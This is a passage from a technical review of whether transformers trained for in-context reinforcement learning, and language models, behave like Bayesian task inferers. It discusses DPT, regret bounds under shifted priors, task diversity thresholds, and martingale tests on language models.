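| Three successes, then a failure | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| A failure, then three successes | 0.78 | 0.66 |

#### Training frequencies

Suppose developers train a second model with G in 60% of tasks instead of 30%, and give both models the same contexts. On the Bayesian account, the odds of G are 3.5 times as high in every context. An ideal DPT's probability of taking B rises from 0.66 to 0.87 after one success and from 0.05 to 0.16 after one failure. A general algorithm with a fixed starting point would behave the same way in both models.

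But training could also adjust the algorithm's starting estimate, so some dependence on frequencies fits both accounts. How that dependence changes as results accumulate is more informative. In the value update above, the starting estimate's influence shrinks by a fifth with each result, whatever the result is, whereas the factor of 3.5 in the odds never shrinks. The test needs contexts that leave both tasks plausible, because if the contexts already made the task clear, task inference could also explain why the frequencies made no difference.

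#### Jumps and gradual updates

When an agent infers which of a few possible tasks it faces, one informative result can change its estimates for many actions, including actions it hasn't tried. A value update that keeps a separate estimate for each action changes only the estimate for the action the agent just took.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found fast changes of this kind in a DPT they trained on 5 × 5 grids with a hidden reward and new sensory inputs in each task. When its context contained a single encounter with the reward, the model performed almost as well as it ever would. Q-learning agents did worse, even after training to convergence on the same context. When the context showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

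This rules out ordinary Q-learning from scratch, but not every learning algorithm, since one that had learned useful features of grids in training could also generalise from a single reward. Gradual change doesn't rule out task inference either, because Bayesian estimates also move in small steps when the range of possible tasks is continuous, as in the update with n + 3.

#### The order of events

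Task inference gives the last two rows of the table the same estimate because they contain the same results, whereas the value update puts more weight on recent results. However, many explicit algorithms ignore order, so a learner that ignores order may still be using one. Ridge regression ignores order, and so does the temporal-difference network of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, because each layer sums over all the transitions. Wang and colleagues also construct a variant, TD(λ), in which order matters.

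Sensitivity to order doesn't rule out Bayesian inference either, since the model may expect payouts to drift. Imperfect training is a more likely explanation if payouts were fixed throughout training, as they were in the bandits where Chen and colleagues found that DPT's choices depended on order. Order sensitivity is therefore useful for testing whether a model matches a specific reference agent, but it is weak evidence for choosing between task inference and an explicit learning algorithm.

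#### Tasks outside training

Suppose A now succeeds 30% of the time and B 50%, a combination that never occurred in training. A's results still don't help identify the task, since A was equally good in G and N. Each success with B multiplies the odds of G by 4.5, and each failure divides them by 8, so over time the odds shift toward N. A model that only infers which of the two tasks it faces therefore settles on A, the worse action, while a value learner that explores enough settles on B.

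Task inference and an explicit learning algorithm can each explain both success and failure on new tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over only the tasks seen in training and one with a continuous prior over the whole range from which those tasks were drawn. A model that succeeds on a new task may therefore have the broader prior, while one that fails may have learned a general algorithm that is accurate only on contexts like those in training, as Lin and colleagues' early failures might suggest. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, reported that DPT generalised to tasks beyond its training distribution. Success or failure can count against the Bayesian account only if the experimenter specifies the prior before running the test.

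### Looking inside the network

Because both sides can explain the behavioural evidence, several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined the computation directly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) used small problems with a known posterior and too many possibilities for a network to memorise. Small transformers matched the exact posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of similar capacity, without attention, did far worse. The paper divides inference into accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored hypotheses by their content. Training can therefore also produce accurate inference over hypotheses, at least in problems built for that purpose.

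*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network uses its beliefs. The models recommended flights to a user with hidden preferences and saw the user's choice after each of five rounds. One model had learned to copy the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another had learned from the users' true choices, which are closer to DPT's labels. In both models, linear readouts could recover beliefs about the user's preferences.

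The researchers then overwrote these beliefs and checked whether the recommendations changed when the Bayesian assistant's would and stayed the same otherwise. The first model scored 0.77 and the second 0.52, where chance is about 0.5. A readable belief can therefore have little influence on what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents in a grid world. Temporal-difference errors could also be readable but have little influence, so Demircan and colleagues' interventions matter more than their correlations.

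Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked how the first model combined its evidence. They blocked some of its attention so that it could either update a belief round by round or gather all the evidence at once, but not both. Its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 with round-by-round updating alone and to 0.68 with all-at-once gathering alone. Neither method fully accounts for the model's behaviour, but the model depends less on round-by-round updating, which more closely resembles a conventional learning algorithm.

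Fang and Rajan's DPT did not choose actions by estimating state values or by planning a path step by step, the two standard methods they looked for. In the grids, they could read a state's value from the network, but the readout was more accurate for values based on straight-line distance to the goal than for values based on the available moves. In branching mazes, they could read values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent through the maze. The network still chose correctly when they blocked its access to the intermediate states, so it was not planning a path through them.

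Fang and Rajan suggest that the network instead solves the grids by working out its position and the direction of the goal, then moving in that direction. In the mazes, only 6 of 127 positions require a left or right turn. The network appears to mark the remembered moves that lie on the path from the entrance to the reward, and to step back towards the entrance everywhere else. Both strategies depend on a structure that all the training tasks shared, as one would expect from the Bayesian account. The results are evidence against two familiar algorithms, but they do not establish that the network performs Bayesian inference, because Fang and Rajan did not compare its states with a posterior.

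## What the account predicts for unfamiliar rewards

On the Bayesian account, a model's response to unfamiliar rewards depends on how probable its prior makes the task behind them. Papers often use "unseen" for three different cases, and the account predicts something different for each. If a new bandit's payout chances come from the training distribution, the model should do as well on it, on average, as on its training tasks. If a task was rare in training, its prior probability is low, so the model needs more evidence to recognise it. If a reward structure never occurred in training, its prior probability may be zero, in which case no evidence can raise it and the model will never learn the structure.

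### What a rare task costs

Corollary 6.2 of Lee and colleagues covers the first two cases. Let C be the largest ratio, over all tasks, between a task's probability at test time and its probability in training. Regret is never negative, so

Σ P_test(task) × regret(task) ≤ C × Σ P_train(task) × regret(task)

The sum on the right is the average regret on training tasks, so the ideal DPT's regret on the test tasks is at most C times the earlier bound for Markov decision processes.

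When the two distributions match, C is 1. Suppose the mean rewards of five arms are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 in training but from 0.5 to 1 at test time. The density of each mean doubles, so C is 2⁵, or 32. If a task that can appear at test time had zero probability in training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

In the two-action example, A gives a reward with probability 0.6 in both tasks, and B gives one with probability 0.9 in task G and 0.2 in task N. G has a prior probability of 0.3. Over ten steps, the posterior sampler's regret averages 0.81. If every test task is G, C is 1/0.3 and the bound is 2.7, while the sampler's actual regret in G is 1.16. The bound can be far looser. A task with a probability of one in a million in training and one in a thousand at test time makes C at least 1,000, even though the task hardly affects the average regret.

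Still, regret can grow in proportion to C. If G made up only 1% of training tasks, the sampler would wait 100 steps on average before its first pull of B, and in G it would lose about 30 wins in that time. One success with B would then raise the probability of G only to 4%, and it would take four in a row to make G more probable than N. A low prior does much less harm in pure prediction, where the extra log-loss for such a task is at most −log 0.01, or 4.6. This is because a predictor receives informative data whatever it predicts, while a decision-maker has to choose the action that produces them. A trained network also sees few examples of a rare task, so its action probabilities there are likely to be less accurate.

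### When no learned task is right

Suppose that A gives a reward 10% of the time and B gives one 50% of the time. B is better, but neither G nor N describes this task.

The agent still learns nothing about the task from pulling A. After 20 pulls of A with only two wins, the posterior probability of G is still 0.3. Under either task, a result that bad has a probability of about five in a million. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one even when neither task explains the results well.

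Pulls of B move the posterior in the wrong direction. A success and a failure together multiply the odds of G by 4.5/8, or 0.5625, a geometric mean of 0.75 per pull. After ten pulls of B with five successes, the probability of G is 2.4%. The sampler chooses B with the current probability of G, so it pulls B less and less often, and its total pulls of B grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps. It settles on A and loses 0.4 wins per step. The Bayes-optimal agent for ten steps does no better in half of all cases, because it starts with B and, if that pull fails, takes A for the other nine steps, however badly A does.

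An agent using the simple value update described earlier would switch to B after two losses, even if it always takes the action with the higher estimate. The losses lower its estimate for A from 0.6 to 0.38, below its starting estimate of 0.41 for B.

The general rule follows from how the odds change. For any action the agent takes, the misfit of a learned task is

D(task) = Σ P_true(r) × log( P_true(r) / P(r | task) )

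with the sum running over the possible rewards. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On average, each pull shifts the log odds between two tasks by the difference between their misfits, so the posterior moves to the learned task that fits best on the actions the agent takes. For B, the misfit is 0.51 for G and 0.22 for N. For A, it is 0.55 for both. The posterior therefore moves to N.

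This rule does not guarantee that the best-fitting task leads to a good action. In the example, the posterior moves to N if B pays less than about 58% of the time and to G if B pays more often, regardless of how often A pays. If A paid 80% of the time and B 65%, the agent would settle on B, again choosing the worse option.

Rewards higher than any in training cause a different problem. Suppose the prior allows each arm's mean reward to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but two arms have mean rewards of 1.5 and 2, with normally distributed noise. The posterior for each arm concentrates just below 1, the nearest value the prior allows, and does so more tightly as the arm is pulled more. A posterior sampler then chooses each arm with probability roughly proportional to its total excess, which is the sum of reward minus 1 over all its pulls. After 20 pulls of the first arm and five of the second,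 these totals are about 10 and 5, so the sampler chooses the worse arm about two times out of three. It eventually favors the better arm, because each pull of that arm adds more to its total on average, but the number of pulls of the worse arm keeps growing as the square root of the number of steps.

These calculations describe exact inference. A trained network might respond differently to contexts that never occur in training, because they add nothing to the loss and so training doesn't determine its response to them. In the two-task example, even 100,000 training contexts with 20 pulls of A each would probably include at most one with two wins or fewer. The prediction that a network will settle on A assumes that it extends its usual inference to such contexts.

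Some evidence suggests that networks keep their training prior even when it is wrong. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks to predict coin tosses when the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments. They used several rules for when the bias changed, and could run an exact Bayesian predictor for two of them. One of these two rules put a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then did the same within each half, and so on. They then tested the networks on sequences whose segments had random lengths. Networks trained under the other rule predicted about as well as the exact predictor with the same wrong prior. Networks trained under the midpoint rule did slightly better than their exact predictor, but this advantage seemed smaller for those that had matched the predictor most closely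 in training.

### Which prior a network learns

Developers usually draw a finite number of training tasks from a wider range. The network's prior could then cover only the tasks they drew, or the whole range. The difference matters for unfamiliar rewards because most tasks in the range have zero probability under the first prior but not under the second.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests which prior a transformer learns. Each output is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and each task has its own vector of eight weights, w. The model sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output in turn. The researchers drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution and trained the model only on those M tasks, with new inputs and noise each time.

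The predictor with the lowest training loss averages the M vectors, giving each one the weight

weight(w) ∝ exp( −Σ (y − w·x)² / 2σ² )

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. For a prior over all possible vectors, the best predictor is ridge regression. On the M training tasks, ridge regression does worse than the weighted average, but on new tasks it does better.

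When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the weighted average and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the model closer to the weighted average, while above it, more sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though a lower training loss was possible. Lack of data per task doesn't explain this, since there were still about 3,900 sequences per task at 2¹⁵ tasks.

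The threshold rose with the number of inputs and the size of the model, and it fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. For a smaller transformer it was only about 2,900 tasks.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* objects that ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a prior over the whole range. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Someone judging a model can't infer its prior from the list of training tasks alone, because the prior also depends on the model's size, its regularisation and the length of training.

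#### Memorising and generalising

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* extends the comparison to other problems. The researchers call the two Bayesian predictors memorising and generalising:

memorising: P(next | context) = Σ P(task | context) × P(next | task), summed over the training tasks

generalising: P(next | context) = ∫ P(task | context) × P(next | task), over the whole range

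The paper covers three settings:

- In the urn setting, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The memorising predictor averages over the urns from training. The generalising predictor counts the balls and gives kind k the probability (n_k + 1)/(n + m), where n_k of the n balls so far were of that kind and there are m kinds.
- Linear regression works much as it does in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
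- In classification, the model sees noisy items with labels and then has to label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the context and recalls the label from training. The generalising predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context.

Suppose every training urn held either 90% or 20% winning balls, and a new urn yields 50 wins in 100 draws. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 20% urn, so it predicts a win with probability 0.2. The generalising predictor gives a probability of 51/102, or one half.

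In all three settings, small transformers behaved mostly like one of the two predictors. They memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they first generalised and then gradually shifted to memorising as training went on. For example, with 64 regression tasks or 256 urns, performance on new tasks improved early in training and later got worse.

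The researchers explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that follow

log( P(memorising) / P(generalising) ) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and stored data of each predictor. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so ΔK grows with their number. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. The loss term then grows with N until the network prefers to memorise. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time of the switch:

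N* = ( ΔK / (γ × ΔL) )^(1/(1−α))

With more tasks, ΔK rises and ΔL falls, so the switch comes much later. To see the switch with 512 urns, the researchers planned for ten million training steps instead of the usual 100,000.

The formula has three free parameters, α, γ and a power applied to the complexity estimates. After the researchers fitted them in each setting, the weighted average predicted the networks' outputs very well, including for combinations of task number and training time left out of the fit. In regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. The fit is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because it used only sequences from training tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the complexity estimate in three of the classification conditions, multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good match.

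The paper also disputes what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that longer training keeps moving the model closer to ridge regression. In the newer experiments, such models approached both predictors at once, but the memorising one faster, so they might still end up memorising after very long training. Both observations can be true, since Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance to each predictor, not which one the model was approaching faster. The newer experiments also used at most 4,096 tasks. Under the formula, the switch may never happen in practice, because N* grows without limit as the two predictors' losses converge.

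Because of the drift, good results on new tasks from an early version of a model don't guarantee good results from the final version.

These experiments all tested prediction, not decisions, so their thresholds don't apply directly to a model like DPT. Such a model chooses its own data, and a wrong prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would reveal the mistake, as in the example with A and B. The number of tasks needed also depends on how much the tasks vary. DPT's 100,000 bandit examples each had their own arm means, which is a lot for five unknowns. In Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal, it trained on only 80 goals, but that was most of the 100 possible ones.

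### How DPT handles new tasks

Lee and colleagues base their claim that DPT generalises beyond its training distribution on tests that changed quite different things, and the reward in any given test may not have been outside the prior.

#### New noise and new kinds of reward

Lee and colleagues tested DPT on bandits with noise levels other than the one used in training. Measured by regret after 500 steps, it was about as robust to the change as Thompson sampling. It also did well when every reward was 0 or 1, whether it gathered its own data or worked from a fixed dataset.

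No training task had such rewards, so strictly speaking these tasks had a prior probability of zero. But here the best-fitting learned task recommends the right action. If a model assumes normal rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3, a learned task in which an arm has mean m misfits an arm with true mean μ by

(μ − m)² / (2 × 0.3²)

plus a term that is the same for every m. The misfit is smallest at m = μ, whatever the rewards look like otherwise. An arm that wins 70% of the time therefore fits best as an arm with normal rewards and a mean of 0.7, and this is a mean the training prior includes.

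Rewards of 0 or 1 from an arm that wins half the time have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the model assumes 0.3, so it gives each pull (0.5/0.3)², or about 2.8, times as much weight as it should. This could lead it to give up on a good arm too early. Still, an agent that only infers which training task it faces should do reasonably well on these bandits, so DPT's success on them is not evidence of a more general learning algorithm.

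#### Held-out goals

The Dark Room here is a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent has 100 steps and earns 1 for each step on the goal. Lee and colleagues kept 20 goals out of training. When they gave DPT data from random movement, with an average total reward of 1.1, it averaged a return of 61.5. If the data included a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there. Random movement can miss the goal, so even an ideal learner couldn't get a perfect average. With expert data, DPT was nearly optimal. Starting from an empty context, it did about as well on the held-out goals as on the training goals.

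This does rule out exact inference over the 80 training goals. An agent with that prior would never aim for a held-out square, and a reward there would have zero probability under all 80 tasks, leaving the posterior undefined. DPT behaved more like an agent with a prior over the whole grid, as the generalising predictor would.

But the reward structure was familiar. Every training task gave a reward of 1 on a single hidden square and 0 elsewhere, and the best route to a held-out square is much like the best route to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues also used the held-out goals as validation data. If they used those results to choose any training settings, the test wasn't fully independent.

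In a variant of this test, the goal stayed in one corner but the effects of the five actions were shuffled. Given 100 random steps, DPT found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out arrangements, with a return of 83. The reward was the same as in training, so only the dynamics were new. Even these were probably just new combinations of familiar effects, since each action would have had each of its possible effects in some training task.

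#### Combining two demonstrations

The most surprising of these tests had three possible tasks. The pretraining data contained expert demonstrations of two of them, and at test time DPT faced the third with only demonstrations of the other two in its context. It combined parts of these demonstrations into a new path that solved the third task. An agent that could only pick one of the two learned tasks and follow its optimal policy probably would not do this. However, Lee and colleagues show only a single path and give no success rate, so it is hard to say how reliable the ability is. The third task also involved reaching a goal, as before.

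Task inference and a general algorithm would differ most on a reward for which the best-fitting learned task recommends a bad action, and none of these tests used one. A test in Dark Room could use a goal square that gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and −1 for every further step spent there. A model that has only learned to find goals would walk to the square and stay, while one that learns from rewards more generally would leave.

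### One model across ten domains

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of DPT as a general-purpose agent. They trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings, and kept 46 tasks for testing. Because the actions are continuous, the model can't list a probability for each. It uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps, so that it can sample from a distribution with more than one peak. The labels came from demonstrators, mostly agents trained separately on each task.

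Scores run from 0% for random play to 100% for the demonstrator. With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in its context, the model scored above 75% on held-out tasks in four domains:

| Domain | What was new in the held-out tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 102% |
| ControlGym (control of physical systems) | Three systems, chosen where possible to have a similar one in training | 100% |
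| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather instead of hot or cool, in the same types of building | 92% |
| CityLearn (energy use in homes) | The last two months of each dataset | 78% |

In most of these, the goal of the task stayed the same and the conditions changed. This was also true of the held-out tasks in MuJoCo, a set of simulated walking and balancing tasks, where Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity by 10% and made the surroundings slightly more viscous. HumEnv comes closer to testing unfamiliar rewards, but it isn't among the four domains with scores above 75%. Its tasks all use the same simulated human body, and the held-out ones require new poses and movements, each with its own reward function.

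High scores here may also require little inference from rewards. On the training tasks in ControlGym, MetaDrive, MuJoCo and Kinetix, the model came close to the demonstrator in its first episode, before it had much context to learn from. In Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the researchers had removed the colours that show which shapes to bring together and which to avoid, so that the model would have to infer the reward, but it probably recognised many of the puzzles from their layout. When the context consists of demonstrations, the model can also do well by copying the actions it sees, whatever the rewards are.

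Starting from an empty context is the better test. In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well without demonstrations as with them. It did worse in Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands manipulate objects, and in Meta-World, where a robot arm had to perform five kinds of manipulation that weren't in training. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models still have a limited ability to explore.

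They also suggest that the model works by posterior sampling, as the original DPT does in theory. Its sampled actions became more alike as they added demonstrations to the context. This is consistent with posterior sampling, but also with any learner that grows more certain, including one that only imitates. The theorem also may not apply, because the training contexts came from demonstrators who knew their task, with varying amounts of noise added to their actions. Such data aren't compliant in Lee and colleagues' sense, and self-delusion might contribute to the model's weaker exploration.

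The model can't be used in a domain with a new format of observations and actions, because each format has its own input and output layers. One of the held-out Bi-DexHands tasks had such a format, and the researchers recorded a score of zero on it.

### Training an agent to notice what it doesn't know

A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior can be confident and wrong, and it can't detect the error from its posterior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* proposes a remedy based on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as in roulette, whereas under ambiguity the probabilities are also unknown. A Bayes-optimal agent treats both the same way, by averaging over its prior.

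An ambiguity-sensitive agent keeps a set of priors instead of one. If it is cautious, it values each action by the worst case in the set:

value(a) = min over priors of Σ P(task) × expected reward of a in that task

Suppose the set in the two-action example contains priors that give G probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. B's expected reward then lies between 0.27 and 0.55, so the agent values it at 0.27 and prefers A. Alternatively, the agent can switch to a safe default, such as stopping, whenever the priors disagree too much.

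A single pessimistic prior can't produce the same behaviour. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, people avoided betting on an urn with an unknown mix of colours, whichever colour won the prize. Someone with one fixed prior who thinks one colour is unlikely to come up should be happy to bet on the other.

The worst-case rule helps only if the set contains the right possibilities. When A really pays 10% of the time, A still has a value of 0.6 under every prior over G and N, so the cautious agent takes A just as the sampler does. More evidence from B doesn't help either, because it makes all the priors converge on N, which is the wrong task.

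The paper proposes training the agent with advice from an ensemble of models. The models tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the agent learns from experience how to act when their advice conflicts. Agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity in basic decision problems. The method relies on the fact that training doesn't determine how a network responds to unfamiliar contexts, so separately trained networks can respond differently. But if all the models extend the same inference to the new task, they will agree on A, and the agent will get no warning.

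In that case, the rewards would be the clearest warning. Two wins in 20 pulls of A are extremely unlikely in both G and N, and a model that also predicted rewards could detect this. The original DPT predicts only the best action, so it has no direct measure of how poorly its learned tasks fit the data.

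## Whether the account carries over to language models

The Bayesian account is easiest to state for models trained on a known set of decision tasks. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and nobody can list the tasks in that text or say how common each one is. Part of the derivation still applies. Next-word prediction minimises log-loss, so the ideal language model averages over the possible sources of the text so far, weighted by their posterior probability. But these sources are not decision tasks, and the most accurate prediction of what comes next isn't necessarily a good action.

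### What is different about text

According to Moeini and colleagues, developers of purpose-trained models most commonly put several episodes of one task in the input and use the desired action at each step as the label. They add that, without strong assumptions, a model that sees only a single trajectory provably can't improve on the policies that generated its data. Ordinary text, by contrast, rarely records many attempts at one task with the reward after each, and the label is whatever the writer wrote next, whether or not it was a good choice.

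Training after pretraining also changes the prior. Developers train the model on examples of helpful answers (instruction tuning) and often by reinforcement learning. This makes some kinds of continuation far more probable than they were in the pretraining text, so even a complete record of that text wouldn't be enough to determine the final prior.

Language models also receive instructions, which on the Bayesian account are one more piece of evidence:

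P(task | instruction, context) ∝ P(task) × P(instruction | task) × P(context | task)

In the two-action example, task G has a prior probability of 0.3, and each success with B multiplies its odds by 4.5. If a prompt contains a statement that the task is G, and such statements are right nine times out of ten in either task, the statement multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability of G to 0.79. This is about as much evidence as one and a half successes with B. A few failures would outweigh it, but a model that treated the statement as certain would ignore them.

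### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed a version of the account for text. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how the text tends to proceed. Biographies, for example, often go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

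A prompt with examples uses this inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers the biography concept and continues with "Polish". But real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept, and by chance they can be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one.

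The main theorem gives a condition under which the examples win anyway. For every wrong concept, it requires

Σ D_j > e_start + e_join

where the sum runs over the words of one example. D_j is the average evidence that word j gives for the true concept over the wrong one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two terms on the right limit how much misleading evidence the start of an example and the join before it can add. If the five words of an example give 0.5 each and the misleading evidence is at most 1.5, every example adds at least 1 to the log odds on average. Ten examples then multiply the odds of the true concept by at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Longer examples help because they contain more words per join.

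When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. It covers only the most probable answer, which is enough for naming nationalities, but a posterior sampler's exploration also depends on the probabilities of the other answers.

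To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents containing about ten million tokens (words of an artificial language). Each document came from one of five equally likely concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, which moves probabilistically between unobserved states and emits a token from each. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this data became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt. The ability to learn from the prompt disappeared when the training data had only one concept or when the transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected from a prior limited to the training concepts.

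A good fit to the training text did not guarantee good inference from prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples per prompt, a 12-layer transformer was right 81% of the time and an LSTM 96%, although the LSTM's loss on held-out documents was slightly higher. Prompts with joins between examples are rare in training, so the training loss hardly measures how well a model handles them. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reordering changes the joins, so it would have some effect on exact inference here too, and the transformer's sensitivity to order alone doesn't refute the account.

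### Predicting a player is not playing well

Xie and colleagues' theory is about predicting text, and it implies little about earning reward. Suppose some web pages record people playing the two-action game. All the players know the correct prior, and 70% are greedy while 30% are posterior samplers. Greedy players never try B, while samplers choose it on the first move with probability 0.3. The ideal text predictor therefore gives B a probability of 0.09 on that move. An ideal DPT would give it 0.3, and the Bayes-optimal agent for a ten-step game would choose it with certainty.

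If the predictor then plays by sampling its own next moves, its choices become evidence about which kind of player the page describes. After it chooses A ten times in a row, the probability that the player is greedy rises from 70% to 99%, and the probability of taking B falls to 0.4%. This is a form of the problem Douglas describes, in which a model implicitly predicts the policy behind its own actions. The predictor behaves as if it had picked one player at the start and imitated that player to the end, so in 70% of games it never tries B. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because its predictions are already the best possible.

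Later training can change what the model is optimised for. Reinforcement learning on many tasks that the model must infer from context again favours the Bayes-optimal agent, but training a model to write answers that people prefer doesn't particularly encourage exploration in tasks such as playing slot machines.

### Do language models update like a Bayesian?

Predicting coin tosses tests inference without a choice of actions, and the exact posterior is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. With no tosses in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating how often the coin landed heads had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did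 somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100%. Including example tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the frequency. Three tosses improved the estimates significantly, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from poor priors, but their measurements make the updates look less Bayesian. They fitted a rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new coin toss. An agent that believes the coin never changes has γ = 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, so in a long sequence the latest toss makes up 12% of the first model's estimate and 53% of the second's. Some discounting is sensible because the coin's chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway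 through these sequences, but one change in 100 tosses doesn't justify basing half of the estimate on the last toss.

In *BayesBench* (2026), a model sees 100 coin tosses, one per turn, and predicts the next toss each time. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the exact answer was far from both. The larger models' overconfidence may come from their training rather than from an error of inference. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, someone predicting the next toss will be right most often by always answering "heads". A model trained to give correct answers could therefore have an accurate posterior and still put nearly all its probability on one answer.

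#### Martingale tests on language models

The test that Chen and colleagues applied to DPT derives from an earlier test for language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for the martingale property, which here means that a model's own continuations shouldn't shift its predictions in any direction on average. They used coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, and short records of whether patients had a fever and a disease. They told the models in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution.

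In the coin and number tests, the model saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations, each either half or twice as long as the observed data. The researchers compared the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half, and measured the correlation between successive values. They then checked whether the results fell within the range an exact Bayesian predictor would produce.

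With short continuations of coin tosses, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with the longer continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 tosses after seeing 100, their predictions drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. On numbers with a mean of −1, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed with short continuations. GPT-3.5's continuations varied too little. The prompt stated that the variance was 1, and a Bayesian predictor's continuations must vary at least that much, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. GPT-3.5's had a variance of only 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.74. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

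Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures over long continuations are the weakest evidence for this, because the researchers expected some of them. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

The conclusion also depends on what the model is assumed to be inferring. As with the order tests on DPT, a model whose prior favors a process that changes over time could update perfectly and still fail the test. Such a prior is more plausible for a language model than for a network trained only on fixed bandits, because a language model is trained on all kinds of lists and may not treat the observations as independent even when the prompt states that they are.

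The tests are therefore good evidence against the claim that these models treat such data as independent draws from one unknown distribution. They don't rule out inference over a much wider range of documents, but testing that broader claim requires specifying a prior.

Instruction tuning may have made the violations worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the comparison and generally did worst, while the largest GPT-3 model came close to the Bayesian predictor on coin tosses. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few tosses, and its uncertainty shrank too slowly as the number of tosses grew.

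### Does safety training remove a behaviour or make it less probable?

If later training changes only the prior, enough examples in the context should bring a suppressed behaviour back. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula. After n examples of some behaviour, the probability of the next one is

Σ ρ_m × p_m^(Kn+1) / Σ ρ_m × p_m^(Kn)

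with both sums over the possible tasks. Here ρ_m is the prior probability of task m, p_m is the probability that task m gives to an example, and K measures how much the model learns from each one. With K = 1 this is Bayes' rule for identical examples.

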